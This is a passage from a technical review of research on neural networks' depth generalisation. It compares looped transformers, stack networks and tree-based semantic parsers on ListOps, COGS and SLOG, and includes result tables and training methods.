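Ray Chowdhury and Caragea put the router through the harder tests they had used for networks that build trees. The training data were the million expressions of ListOps-DG2, none of them nested more than six deep. The router trained with 20 loops and ran 24 or 48 in the test. The table shows its accuracy in percent, with CRvNN, which gradually merges neighbouring symbols into a tree, for comparison:

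| Test | Router, 24 loops | Router, 48 loops | CRvNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 8–10 | 95 | 91 | 100 |
| 200–300 symbols | 33 | 29 | 99.9 |
| 500–600 symbols | 26 | 16 | 99.8 |
| 900–1,000 symbols | 18 | 14 | 99 |
| 10 arguments | 68 | 73 | 67 |
| 15 arguments | 56 | 61 | 46 |

The router had little trouble with a few more levels of nesting, but it failed on longer expressions. That failure can't be due to length alone, because the long expressions can also be up to 20 levels deep. At two loops per level, 20 levels would take at least 40 loops, so 24 were too few for the deepest expressions. Running 48 loops should have been enough, but it made the results worse, even at depths 8 to 10. This is the same pattern as overthinking on chains.

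More loops raised the router's score on long lists by about five percentage points, and the router also scored higher than CRvNN on those tests. On logical formulas with twelve connectives, the router scored 74% with 15 loops and 73% with 30, while CRvNN scored 92%.

The two models have nearly the same formulas, despite the gap between them. Geometric attention weights positions the way CRvNN finds its nearest surviving neighbour, and both models blend old and new vectors through a gate. But the router never removes a symbol, so a list can keep receiving attention after it has been evaluated. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suggest that permanently removing symbols makes it easier for CRvNN to ignore finished parts consistently. CRvNN also stops by itself, while someone has to choose the number of loops for the router.

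### Counting brackets

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, constrain a looped transformer much more tightly. Their network counts brackets to find the most deeply nested lists, evaluates only those, and repeats until no brackets are left.

For the worked expression, a running count adds 1 at each opening bracket and subtracts 1 at each closing one:

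| Symbols | [ MAX 2 | [ MIN 8 5 | ] | [ SM 7 | [ MED 1 4 6 | ] | ] | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The highest count, 3, marks the MED list except for its closing bracket. A second count from right to left picks up that bracket. Each loop then has four stages:

1. The network selects all positions with the highest count and ignores the rest. If several separate lists are equally deep, it treats each as a group of its own.
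2. Within each group, attention adds up the codes of the operator and its arguments. The sum for the MED list records one MED, one 1, one 4 and one 6.
3. A small network turns this sum into the value of the list, here 4.
4. The value replaces the operator, and the other symbols of the list become blank. A gate leaves everything outside the selected lists unchanged.

The expression is now effectively [MAX 2 [MIN 8 5] [SM 7 4]]. The highest count is 2, so the second loop evaluates MIN and SM together, and the third evaluates MAX. MIN could have been evaluated in the first loop, but this network always evaluates one level per loop, starting with the deepest, so an expression of depth *d* takes exactly *d* loops.

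In ListOps, two neighbouring lists, such as a MIN list and an SM list, would merge into one group because nothing separates the first list's closing bracket from the second's opening bracket. Ito and colleagues therefore add a blank after each closing bracket.

They first set the weights by hand, apart from a small network trained on the truth table. They proved that this 280-parameter version correctly evaluates every fully bracketed Boolean expression of any depth. Then they trained the same design from random weights on Boolean logic, arithmetic modulo 10 and ListOps, using only expressions of depth 1 and 2. The network had to learn which symbols raise or lower the count, which symbols should attend to which, and the values of the operations. They built in the counting procedure, the selection of the highest count and the stopping rule.

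All ten training runs succeeded on arithmetic, and nine of ten succeeded on each of the other two tasks. The successful networks got every test expression right at depths 3 to 30, with 100 expressions per depth. ListOps expressions of depth 30 averaged about 18,000 symbols, and the longest had 41,389. The networks evaluated them in 30 loops, whereas a recurrent network would take one step per symbol.

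For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary looped transformers on the same bracketed expressions and told them the true depth at test time, so that they could run the right number of loops. They tried three ways of encoding positions. They also trained CRvNN on ListOps. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model | Arithmetic, depth 3 | Depth 10 | Boolean, depth 3 | Depth 10 | ListOps, depth 3 | Depth 10 |
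|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, learned positions | 10 | 5 | 55 | 48 | 37 | 7 |
| Looped, RoPE positions | 18 | 0 | 50 | 12 | 43 | 8 |
| Looped, FIRE positions | 23 | 3 | 61 | 44 | 38 | 12 |
| CRvNN | – | – | – | – | 67 | 17 |
| Ito and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Guessing | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The results for the looped transformers leave out runs that failed to learn the training depths. On arithmetic and ListOps, only one run in five learned them for each way of encoding positions, so each of those figures comes from a single network. Other runs might have learned depths 1 and 2 with more training, and Ito and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They show that a network can learn two levels of nesting and still fail at three, even with the right number of loops.

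CRvNN's result depends heavily on the training data. It was almost perfect at depths 8 to 10 after training up to depth 6, but after training on only depths 1 and 2, its accuracy fell to 43% at depth 4 and 30% at depth 5. It had about 118 times as many parameters as the bracket-counting network. A flexible network can probably fit two levels in many ways that do not extend to a third, while the bracket counter has few such ways.

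### Why the bracket counter is exact

With two or three arguments and ten digits, there are 4 × (100 + 1,000) = 4,400 ListOps expressions of depth 1, and the training set contained all of them. A deeper expression only adds brackets, because once its inner lists have been replaced by digits, the list around them is one of the same 4,400. The network could therefore learn the correct value of every list it would have to evaluate.

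The same argument explains why depth should not matter in a recursive neural network with the correct tree, but here its conditions hold exactly. After every loop, the network rounds each vector to the exact code of a symbol or to zero. A computed 4 therefore has the same code as a 4 in the input, and small errors cannot build up. The network also stops by itself when no brackets remain, so extra loops can't damage a finished answer.

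The same restrictions narrow what it can do:

- Every expression must have complete and correct brackets. Without them, the network has nothing to count.
- A list can have at most three arguments. The other ListOps models trained with up to five, and then had difficulty with 10 or 15. Longer lists would need a larger table of operations, or extra brackets that break them into smaller ones.
- The order of the arguments must not matter. The network only adds up the symbols of a list, so it cannot tell 7 − 4 from 4 − 7.
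- The task must consist of separate local operations. Long addition, where a carried digit can affect the whole result, doesn't fit the design.

The training targets also contain slightly more information than the final answer, because they place it at the position of the outermost operator and require all other positions to end up blank. They don't give the value of any inner list.

It's hard to say which restriction matters most, because the bracket counter differs from an ordinary looped transformer in its symbol selection, attention, exact codes and stopping rule all at once. The Neural Data Router also has a gate, but the gate's values are continuous and the model must learn when a list is ready. Its accuracy was close to perfect only up to a few levels beyond its training depth.

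### Networks with a stack

A program can also handle nesting with a stack. At an opening bracket, it puts its unfinished result on the stack, works on the inner expression, and takes the result back at the closing bracket. The stack grows by one entry with each level of nesting, so its memory grows with the input, unlike the hidden state of an ordinary recurrent network. *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of repeating a string in reverse, which a network with an unlimited stack can do by storing the symbols and then taking them off.

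Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested several network designs, including a recurrent network with a stack, on 15 tasks. At each symbol, this network assigns weights to three actions: adding an entry, removing one, or leaving the stack alone. The new stack is the weighted average of the three results, so the weighting can be trained with ordinary gradients. All the networks were trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested on inputs of 41 to 500.

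One task was to evaluate arithmetic expressions with brackets, where guessing scores 20%. The best of ten runs for each design gave these results:

| Network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network with stack | 96.1 |
| Recurrent network with tape | 95.4 |
| LSTM | 59.2 |
| Recurrent network | 41.3 |
| Transformer | 32.5 |

The tape is a more flexible memory that the network can move along in both directions. Delétang and colleagues looked at how the successful network used its stack and found that it had learned the procedure a programmer would choose, without being told what brackets mean. It stored its last result at an opening bracket, left the stack unchanged while reading numbers and operators, and retrieved the result at a closing bracket.

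The test measures length generalisation and does not separate expressions by depth. Longer expressions are likely to include deeper ones, but the network could score 96.1% overall and still do poorly on the deepest. That score also comes from the best run, so it doesn't show how a typical run performs. The network with the stack did not solve every task with nested structure. It scored 56.2% on finding an unknown number in an equation, below the LSTM's 67.8%. This task requires tracking several possible values at once, because the result of the equation comes only at the end.

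A stack processes symbols one at a time from left to right, while a transformer reads them all in parallel. Several researchers have tried to combine the two. *Stack Attention* (DuSell and Chiang, 2023) replaces ordinary attention with an operation that manages a stack. One version follows a single mixture of stack actions. The other tracks many possible sequences of actions at once, which it needs for strings whose structure can stay ambiguous until the end. In theory, this second version can recognise any context-free language, meaning any set of strings whose rules let phrases contain other phrases, as matched brackets do. It learned such languages better than a standard transformer, including one as hard to parse as any context-free language, and it needed no parses in training.

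*A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) uses the name "stack attention" for a different mechanism. Its attention points to the earlier symbol that would be at the top of a stack, without building a separate stack. Pushdown layers, a 2023 design for language models, also give a transformer a kind of stack, but they learn from sentences together with their parses, so they are less relevant to whether a network can do without trees. In 2025, DuSell and Cotterell tested stack networks that needed no parses, but they did not test deeper nesting.

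The evidence that stacks help with depth generalisation is thinner than the evidence for looped transformers. It includes good theory and a clear result on longer expressions, but no test that, like ListOps-DG, raises the depth while keeping the length within the training range.

### A tree under another name?

Ito and colleagues don't give their network a tree, but the bracket counts contain all the information in one. A branch begins where the count rises and ends where it falls. In every loop, the network divides the deepest symbols into groups and replaces each group with a single value. Together, these groups form the expression's tree, from the leaves to the root. The researchers acknowledge that the parse is already explicit in the input, so the network counts brackets without inferring any structure.

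One can object that the network never represents the whole tree at once. At any moment it represents only which symbols are deepest, and it discards them after evaluating them. It also has to learn from examples which symbols are brackets. A running total is far simpler than a parser, and it would be odd to say that every program that counts brackets contains a tree.

But the definition of explicit tree structure given at the start depends on what the design forces a model to combine, not on how the model stores it. CRvNN doesn't store a complete tree either, but it counts as building one because it must merge neighbours until a single vector remains. The bracket counter has even less freedom, because if it learned to treat no symbol as a bracket, all counts would be zero and it would stop before doing anything. By the same standard, it builds a tree, although one that is very easy to find.

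A stack makes tree-like computation easy but does not require it. In Delétang and colleagues' arithmetic task, the additions to the stack and removals from it match the brackets one for one, so they also trace the tree. But the same kind of network reversed a string by storing all the symbols and then taking them back, without grouping them, and it checked whether a string had an even number of a certain symbol without storing anything. A stack is therefore an inductive bias towards trees, and a network that uses one to evaluate nested expressions has learned to follow the tree.

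The Neural Data Router is even further from building a tree. Each position can attend to any near match on either side, and several positions can use the same symbol. Information can flow along paths that cross, which is impossible in a tree over neighbouring parts. On ListOps, the router appears to evaluate from the innermost list outwards, but it also learned to do this. Even if tree structure matters, the router shows that a network can go at least two to four levels deeper than it was trained on without having a tree built in.

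Building a tree is not enough either. CRvNN has to build one, and it still failed at depth 4 after training at depths 1 and 2. Unlike CRvNN, the bracket counter has a fixed rule for turning brackets into groups, and its values stay exact. That rule does not help with a sentence such as "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", where no symbol marks the end of a clause.

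## Why did tree-based parsers seem necessary for deeper sentences?

Two papers from 2022 compared sequence-to-sequence models with parsers that infer the tree of an English sentence. Both used COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical forms. One is by Weißenhorn and colleagues, and the other is *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, by Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller, who also worked on the Weißenhorn paper.

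The argument for tree-based parsers starts from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. Most tests in COGS amount to filling a slot in a template, but people also understand sentences with structures they have never seen. A parser that combines meanings along a tree applies the same operations to new structures as to old ones, whereas nothing built into a model that turns one string into another makes it do so.

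### How the AM parser builds a meaning

Take the sentence "Ava saw a ball in a bowl on the table". Its logical form in COGS is

`*table(x9); see.agent(x1, Ava) AND see.theme(x1, x3) AND ball(x3) AND ball.nmod.in(x3, x6) AND bowl(x6) AND bowl.nmod.on(x6, x9)`

The numbers are the positions of the words, counting from zero, and the star stands for "the". The AM parser doesn't write this string directly. It first builds a graph with the same content, in three stages:

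1. A neural network chooses a graph fragment for each word. "Saw" gets a node labelled "see" with two edges, "agent" and "theme", that lead to empty slots. "Ava", "ball", "bowl" and "table" each get a single node. "In" and "on" get a node with one edge to the noun they modify and another to a slot for the noun that follows. "The" gets a node that attaches to its noun, and "a" gets nothing.
2. A second network scores possible links between pairs of words, and the parser picks a tree from the best links. "Saw" links to "Ava" and "ball", "ball" to "in", "in" to "bowl", "bowl" to "on", "on" to "table", and "table" to "the".
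3. Fixed rules join the fragments along the tree. The operation APP (apply) puts one graph into an empty slot of another, as when "Ava" fills the agent slot of "see". The operation MOD (modify) attaches a modifier to a node, as when "in a bowl" attaches to "ball".

A program then turns the graph back into a logical form and puts its parts in the order COGS expects.

Adding "on the floor" to the sentence requires a few more fragments and links, but no new kinds of either. The third stage involves no learning, so it works equally well at any depth. The parser can still choose a wrong fragment or link, but it has practised each kind of choice on shallower sentences.

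Weißenhorn and colleagues trained their parser without correct trees, so it had to find trees that produce the right graph. Training still required information about which word each graph node belongs to, which the variable numbers in COGS provide.

### LeAR

The other tree-based parser is LeAR, from *Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2021). Like the Gumbel-tree model, it builds a binary tree by greedy merging. When it classifies a phrase as complete, it replaces the phrase's vector with one of a few learned symbols (only two for COGS). A phrase can therefore have the same representation at the next merge however deep it is, as with "a bowl" and "a bowl on the table on the floor".

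Another part of the network assigns each complete phrase a meaning or an operation. If *f* is a way of combining two phrases and *m* gives the meaning of a phrase, there must be an operation *g* such that

m(f(a, b)) = g(m(a), m(b))

Interpreting a combined phrase must give the same meaning as combining the meanings of its parts. The network chooses *g* from a list that a person has to design for each task. It learns by reinforcement, with a reward for overlap between its logical form and the correct one.

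LeAR scored 97.7% on COGS. Accuracy fell to 94.5% when the model didn't replace phrases with symbols. It fell to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues represented each phrase by LSTM vectors from its two ends instead of composing it with a TreeLSTM. These scores are averages over all 21 kinds of generalisation, so they don't show how much of the loss was on recursion.

### Results on COGS

For comparison, the two 2022 papers used BART and T5, which are encoder-decoder transformers pretrained on large amounts of text. BERT is a pretrained encoder similar to RoBERTa. The table shows the percentage of logical forms that each model got exactly right. In the two recursion tests, the training examples go up to depth 2 and the test examples cover depths 3 to 12.

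| Model | Prepositional phrases | Clauses | Phrase on subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeAR | 99 | 100 | 93 |
| AM parser with BERT and distances | 99 | 100 | 78 |
| AM parser with BERT | 41 | 100 | 49 |
| AM parser with distances, no BERT | 98 | 100 | 26 |
| BART | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| T5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Best specialised sequence model | 39 | 12 | 0 |

BART and the two AM parsers with BERT had a larger training set than the others, but the extra sentences only repeat certain words and add no new structures.

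BART's accuracy on prepositional phrases falls quickly with depth, while the accuracy of LeAR and the AM parser with distances stays almost level up to depth 12. If all ten depths are equally common, a model that can handle only depth 3 would score 10%, about the same as BART. LeAR's errors on this test are unrelated to depth. Its entire 1.5% error rate comes from 15 of the 1,000 test sentences, which it skips because they contain a word that never occurs in training.

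The "distances" in the table give the AM parser information about how far apart two words are. They matter because "on the table" could describe either the ball or the bowl. In COGS, such a phrase always attaches to the nearest noun on its left, though English doesn't require this. Without distances, the AM parser often attached a phrase to the wrong noun in the middle of a long chain. Its design allows this error because a noun can have any number of modifiers. Clauses don't have this problem, because a verb such as "said" has only one slot for a clause. A tree is therefore not enough by itself. With BERT, accuracy on prepositional phrases was 41% without distances and 99% with them.

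Pretraining contributed little to depth generalisation. On the smaller training set, the AM parser with distances scored 97% on prepositional phrases with BERT and 98% without it. The parser without distances scored 36% with BERT and 61% without it. BERT helped mainly in the last column of the table, where it raised the accuracy of the parser with distances from 26% to 72%. Even without pretraining, the AM parser with distances averaged 75% on the three structural tests, compared with 17% for the best specialised sequence model.

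The last column tests a new position instead of greater depth. Training has sentences such as "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the test has "The cake on the table burned". Every sequence model scored 0%, although the test sentences are no longer than those in training. Yao and Koller take this as evidence that length cannot fully explain these models' failures. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 tended to produce a meaning in which the baby screams the tray, as if "tray" were the object in a familiar kind of sentence.

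One sequence-to-sequence system, by Qiu and colleagues, got every structural test right, but it was trained on extra examples generated by a grammar, including deeper sentences. According to Yao and Koller, it could handle sentences as deep as those examples but no deeper, so it does not show depth generalisation.

### Syntax without meaning, and meaning with syntax

Weißenhorn and colleagues tested whether sequence models fail because the logical forms are awkward to write. They had BART write the syntax tree of each sentence instead, in the form `(NP (Det a) (N rose))` for "a rose". BART got 8% of the trees right on prepositional-phrase recursion and 4% on clause recursion.

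The Neural Berkeley Parser scored 98% and 95% on the same tests. It is a chart parser, which treats every stretch of words as a possible phrase and finds the best tree by working from short stretches to long ones. Its output is always a tree over all the words of the sentence, so it cannot stop halfway or omit a word.

Yao and Koller reported that T5 scored 9% and 7% on this task, and that BART reached 22% and 9% with other settings. They selected the best version of each model using sentences from the generalisation set, which should have favoured these models.

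A sequence model might also fail because it cannot find the structure of a deeper sentence. In a second control, BART received the correct syntax tree as text, in both training and testing, and had to write the logical form. In Yao and Koller's version, BART scored 8% on deeper nesting of prepositional phrases and 5% on deeper nesting of clauses. Although the tree didn't help with deeper recursion, BART could make some use of it. In experiments by Weißenhorn and colleagues, adding the tree raised accuracy from 55% to 98% on sentences whose object was a name that had appeared only by itself in training.

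Restricting attention to the links of a parse tree did no better on COGS, though it had helped on another task. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (Kim, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2021) applied this restriction to a transformer that judged whether a question and a database query meant the same thing. The chance that the model ranked a matching pair above a mismatched one rose from 0.887 to 0.906, and to 0.966 with extra links between identical names. When Yao and Koller applied a similar restriction to BART's encoder on COGS, accuracy was 5% on prepositional phrases and 0.1% on clauses.

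In *Forming Trees with Treeformers*, Patel and Flanigan (2022) gave a transformer an extra layer that computes a vector for every phrase up to ten words long. The layer composes each possible pair of smaller phrases and takes a weighted average of the results, so it blends all possible trees. They left the decoder unchanged, and overall accuracy on COGS rose by only 1.6 percentage points.

These results fit the view that the tree must determine how the model builds its output, and that giving the model a tree is not enough. In the AM parser, the tree determines which fragments combine, whereas BART can be given a correct tree and still produce output unrelated to it.

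However, two further experiments by Yao and Koller suggest that much of the difficulty lies in writing the output. In the first, the models had to write the part of speech of each word, such as "Det N V" for "The cake burned". BART scored 19% on prepositional phrases and 6% on clauses, and T5 scored 4% on both. A simple lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag scored 100% and 98%. The table has no tree and cannot represent recursion, but it always produces exactly one tag per word. Yao and Koller count it as "structure-aware" because they use the term for any model with built-in linguistic knowledge beyond word order, whether or not it has a tree.

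In the second experiment, the model read a sentence such as "Ava saw a ball in a bowl on the table on the floor" and had to answer "What did Ava see?" by copying the right words. T5 scored 97% on prepositional phrases and 95% on clauses, although the longest test answers had 57 symbols and the longest training answers had 19. This shows that a sequence model can write outputs that are longer and more deeply nested than any in training if the task is simple enough. It doesn't show that T5 understood the nesting, because a simple rule, such as copying everything after the verb, is often enough to produce the right answer.

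### A wider range of structures

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) keeps the three structural tests from COGS and adds 14 more. One addition is centre embedding, as in "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". The embedded verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, so the model has to match each verb to its subject like nested brackets.

SLOG trains on depths 0 to 2 and 4, then tests depth 3 and depths 5 to 12. Depth 3 is new but lies within the training range, so a failure there can't come from excessive length or depth. The scoring ignores the order of the parts of a logical form and the numbering of its variables. The table shows accuracy in percent for a transformer without pretraining, T5, the 2023 language model LLaMA and the AM parser:

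| Structure | Depth | Transformer | T5 | LLaMA | AM parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 3 | 98.7 | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrases | 5–12 | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100 |
| Clauses | 3 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Clauses | 5–12 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100 |
| Centre embedding | 3 | 0 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 100 |
| Centre embedding | 5–12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 |

Li and colleagues also divided the deeper sentences by whether their logical forms were longer than 229 symbols, the maximum in training. The three transformers got all of the longer ones wrong. On the rest, LLaMA scored 46% on prepositional phrases, 40% on clauses and 0% on centre embedding, and the other two transformers did no better on any of the three structures. Length is therefore part of the problem, but greater depth causes errors even when the length is familiar. The AM parser scored 100% on all three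 structures in both groups.

Over all 17 tests, the AM parser scored 70.8%, T5 40.6%, LLaMA 40.1% and the transformer without pretraining 27.1%. The AM parser was weak on questions and relative clauses. On questions such as "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", it scored 0% and T5 scored 25%. Linking "what" to its distant verb, "saw", would cross another link, which the tested version of the parser doesn't allow. On questions such as "What did Emma give to the cat?", T5 scored 98.5% and the AM parser only 29.4%, with large differences between runs. These questions need graph fragments that are rare in training. So a model without a tree can do better than a tree-based parser on some unfamiliar structures, though not on deeper recursion.

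*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) reports what is now the highest score on SLOG, 90.7%. Its parser gives each word a type that specifies what the word combines with and on which side. For example, a verb might need a noun phrase to its left. A fixed chart procedure then builds the tree. The score depends on a larger pretrained encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large. With a BERT encoder the same size as the AM parser's, it scored 75.9%.

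Most of this parser's advantage over the AM parser comes from phrases in new positions, and it is much worse at nested clauses. With BERT, it scored 19% on clauses at depth 3 and 18% at depths 5 to 12. Replacing BERT with DeBERTa raised these scores to 82% and 65%, though results varied widely between runs. T5 and LLaMA, which have no built-in tree, did far better than the BERT version at depth 3. The fixed procedure for building trees almost always recovers the right meaning when the types are correct, so the errors must come from the network that predicts each word's type.

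In a second parser, the network learns some of the rules of combination itself. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, reduces each word's BERT vector to one of 32 codes. The parser then updates every position up to 60 times with a single learned rule that uses only that position and its two neighbours. This makes the network similar to a looped transformer that can attend only to adjacent words. It scored 67.3% overall on SLOG, with 100% on all six depth tests but 0% on prepositional phrases attached to subjects.

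This network has no written rules for combining words, but it still depends on trees. Wei derived its training targets from parse trees, and a conventional parser turns its output into logical forms. The results therefore show that repeated local updates can learn to follow a tree to greater depths, but not that a parser can work without one.

### From failed models to a general requirement

Weißenhorn and colleagues conclude that compositional generalisation requires compositional parsers. They acknowledge that claims about whole classes of models call for caution. But many researchers had tried to improve sequence-to-sequence models on COGS, and all of these models still did worse than the parsers on structural tests. Yao and Koller likewise note that experiments on a finite set of models can support a claim about a whole class but never fully prove it.

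There is good evidence that the sequence-to-sequence models of that period had difficulty with deeper sentences. The evidence that all models without trees would have the same difficulty is weaker, because the models compared shared other traits. They all wrote the output one symbol at a time, and the experiments with parts of speech and questions suggest that this caused much of the difficulty. They were also small by current standards. The version of BART had 140 million parameters, and T5 had 220 million.

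The successful parsers had advantages besides a tree. The AM parser chooses one fragment per word, so a longer sentence automatically gets a longer logical form, and a program puts the parts in order. LeAR has a list of operations designed for the task. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the tree from that of these features.

The two recursion tests in COGS don't clearly require a tree either. Each new phrase or clause comes at the end of the previous one, so a program can process them in a loop without going back to unfinished material. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) makes this point about a hand-written program that uses only operations a transformer can perform. It also cites a score of 52% on clause recursion for an ordinary transformer trained on a revised form of COGS,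 so the output format partly explains the scores near zero. Centre embedding is a harder test because the outer clauses stay unfinished until the inner ones end.

Structural biases weaker than an explicit tree can help even with centre embedding. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) describes two versions of T5 further pretrained on artificial changes to sentence structure. Neither final model contains an explicit tree, but they did 8 and 14 percentage points better than the original T5 on centre embedding at depth 5 or more.

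One model that handles deeper recursion without a tree would refute the general claim. Koller himself developed a candidate with Lindemann and Titov in 2023. Their parser first collects the symbols of the logical form unordered, then arranges them.

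## How did a parser without trees reach deeper recursion?

A word tends to contribute the same symbols, or tokens, to a logical form wherever it occurs. "Slept", for instance, contributes *sleep*, *agent* and a variable. The parser of Lindemann and colleagues relies on this regularity. It has two stages, neither of which uses a tree. The tagging stage predicts which tokens each word contributes but not their order, and the ordering stage arranges all the tokens into one sequence.

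The COGS test sentence "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced" has depth 3, one more than in training. Its logical form is

`*cat(x10); say.agent(x1, Emma) AND say.ccomp(x1, x4) AND know.agent(x4, Noah) AND know.ccomp(x4, x7) AND see.agent(x7, Lucas) AND see.ccomp(x7, x11) AND dance.agent(x11, x10)`

where "ccomp" links a verb to the clause that follows it. Lindemann and colleagues remove the brackets, commas and other symbols that a program can put back later. This leaves 31 tokens:

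`* cat 10 say .agent 1 Emma say .ccomp 1 4 know .agent 4 Noah know .ccomp 4 7 see .agent 7 Lucas see .ccomp 7 11 dance .agent 11 10`

### Tagging the words

The parser tags each word with a multiset, a collection that has no order but can contain the same item several times. One correct tagging of the sentence is:

| Word | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Emma, Noah, Lucas | the name itself |
| said | say, say, .agent, .ccomp, 1, 1 |
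| knew | know, know, .agent, .ccomp, 4, 4, 4 |
| saw | see, see, .agent, .ccomp, 7, 7, 7 |
| that | none |
| the | * |
| cat | cat, 10, 10 |
| danced | dance, .agent, 11, 11 |

"Knew" contributes its number three times and "said" only twice, because "knew" also has to appear as the clause that "said" takes. "Saw" is one level deeper than "knew" and follows the same pattern. The tagging stage therefore has to detect whether a verb is inside another clause, but not how deep it is.

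For every word *i* and every token *v* in the vocabulary, the network predicts the number of copies, zᵢᵥ:

P(zᵢᵥ = k) = exp(hᵢ · wᵥₖ + bᵥₖ) / Σₗ exp(hᵢ · wᵥₗ + bᵥₗ)

The vector hᵢ comes from RoBERTa and a small additional network, and each combination of token and count has its own learned w and b. An ordinary decoder compares the scores of all tokens to choose the next one in the output. This model instead compares the scores of the possible counts of one token, to predict whether "knew" contributes zero, one or two copies of *know*. It treats all these counts as independent given the sentence.

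Two shortcuts make the task easier. First, a program extracts a lexicon from the training data. The lexicon lists output tokens for some words, so the network only has to predict how many copies of them to use. Second, the network handles variables by predicting how many copies of a word's position number to output, so it can produce the right number for word 40 even if 40 never occurred in training.

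### Learning which word contributed what

The training data contain sentences and logical forms, but do not show which word is responsible for which token. Lindemann and colleagues therefore train the network to get the total count of each token right. If *m* is the correct total, its probability is

P(all words contribute m) = Σₖ P(first word contributes k) × P(the others contribute m − k)

The same formula then applies to the remaining words, until none are left.

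The logical form of "Emma slept" contains *sleep* once. If the network gives "slept" an 80% chance of contributing one copy and "Emma" a 10% chance, and both contribute none otherwise, the probability of exactly one copy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Training can raise this probability by making "slept" more likely to contribute the token and "Emma" less likely. Sentences about other people sleeping have the same effect, because their logical forms also contain *sleep*. At the start of training, the researchers also use word alignments from a 1993 statistical translation method wherever these are reliable enough.

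The trained network then labels the training sentences with their most probable multisets, and these labels become the training data for the ordering stage.

### Ordering the tokens by jumps

The ordering stage chooses a first token and then jumps from token to token until it has visited each one exactly once. In the example, it should start at `*`, jump to `cat`, then to `10`, then to `say`, and so on. An order y₁, y₂, …, yₙ has the score

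start(y₁) + jump(y₁, y₂) + … + jump(yₙ₋₁, yₙ) + end(yₙ)

A neural network computes each jump score from the two tokens and the vectors of the words that contributed them. It uses the Neural Data Router's geometric attention, which favours the nearest match.

The correct order for the example has 30 jumps. Eighteen stay among the tokens of a single word, and eleven lead to a word at most four places away. The remaining jump goes from "cat" back to "said", because COGS lists nouns with "the" at the start. Adding another clause with a name as its subject lengthens only this jump and adds more short jumps of the same kinds as the others, which may be why the parser can handle deeper sentences.

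Repeated tokens make the right jumps harder to learn. "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced" has three copies of `.agent` and two of `.ccomp`, so there are 3! × 2! = 12 ways to assign the copies without changing the output. For example, "said" and "knew" can swap their `.agent` tokens. But a parser that learns this swap makes errors in a sentence such as "Emma knew that James slid", where "slid" contributes `.theme` instead of `.agent` because the sliding happens to James. The parser would write that Emma is what is known and that James slides something.

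Training therefore alternates between two steps instead of prescribing one order. The first step finds which of the orders that produce the correct output is closest to the network's current prediction, and the second adjusts the network towards that order. Both steps work with blends of several orders.

### Searching for the best order

Thirty-one tokens have about 8 × 10³³ possible orders. Lindemann and colleagues prove that finding the highest-scoring one is NP-hard by relating it to the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether a route along the links of a network can visit every point exactly once. An order of *n* points has *n* − 1 jumps. If each jump between linked points scores 1 and every other jump scores 0, the best order scores *n* − 1 when such a route exists and less when it doesn't. A fast method for finding the best order would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian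 path problem, and no one knows a fast method that always solves it.

The parser solves an easier problem with fractions. Let Uᵢⱼ be the degree to which token *i* occupies position *j* in the output, and let Wᵢⱼₖ be the degree to which it does so directly after token *k*. The parser maximises

Σ Uᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ + Σ Wᵢⱼₖ jump(k, i) + τ(H(U) + H(W))

where *s* contains the start and end scores. Three constraints keep the fractions consistent:

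- The values of U add up to 1 for each token and for each position.
- Adding up Wᵢⱼₖ over all possible predecessors *k* gives Uᵢⱼ.
- Adding up Wᵢⱼₖ over all possible successors *i* gives the degree to which token *k* occupies position *j* − 1.

Without the last term of the formula, this would be a linear program, whose solution changes only in jumps and so gives no useful gradient. The entropy H is larger when the fractions are more evenly spread, so including it makes the solution change smoothly. A smaller τ gives a more clear-cut result.

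Lindemann and colleagues solve the problem with a method that Lev Bregman published in 1967. It starts with the values exp(score/τ) and goes through groups of constraints in turn, each time making the smallest change that satisfies the current group. Each change has a simple formula, such as dividing a row of numbers by their sum, and gradients can pass through all of them. *Enhancing Structural Inductive Biases of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Semantic Parsing and Beyond* (Lindemann, 2025) gives an example in which the order becomes clear first at both ends of the output and then towards the middle, over about ten passes.

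The final fractions may not specify a single order, so a standard assignment algorithm picks the order that fits them best. That order may not have the highest score. The table W grows with the cube of the number of tokens, from about 30,000 entries for the example to a million for 100 tokens. Beyond that length, the parser becomes slow.

### Which stage fails on COGS

The table shows average percent accuracy on COGS, over ten training runs for the new parser. "Any order" means the conjuncts (the parts joined by AND) may come in a different order from the reference.

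| Model | Clauses | Prepositional phrases | Phrase on subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parser | 79 | 85 | 9 |
| New parser, any order | 82 | 91 | 33 |
| New parser without lexicon | 71 | 82 | 5 |
| T5 | 13 | 18 | 0 |

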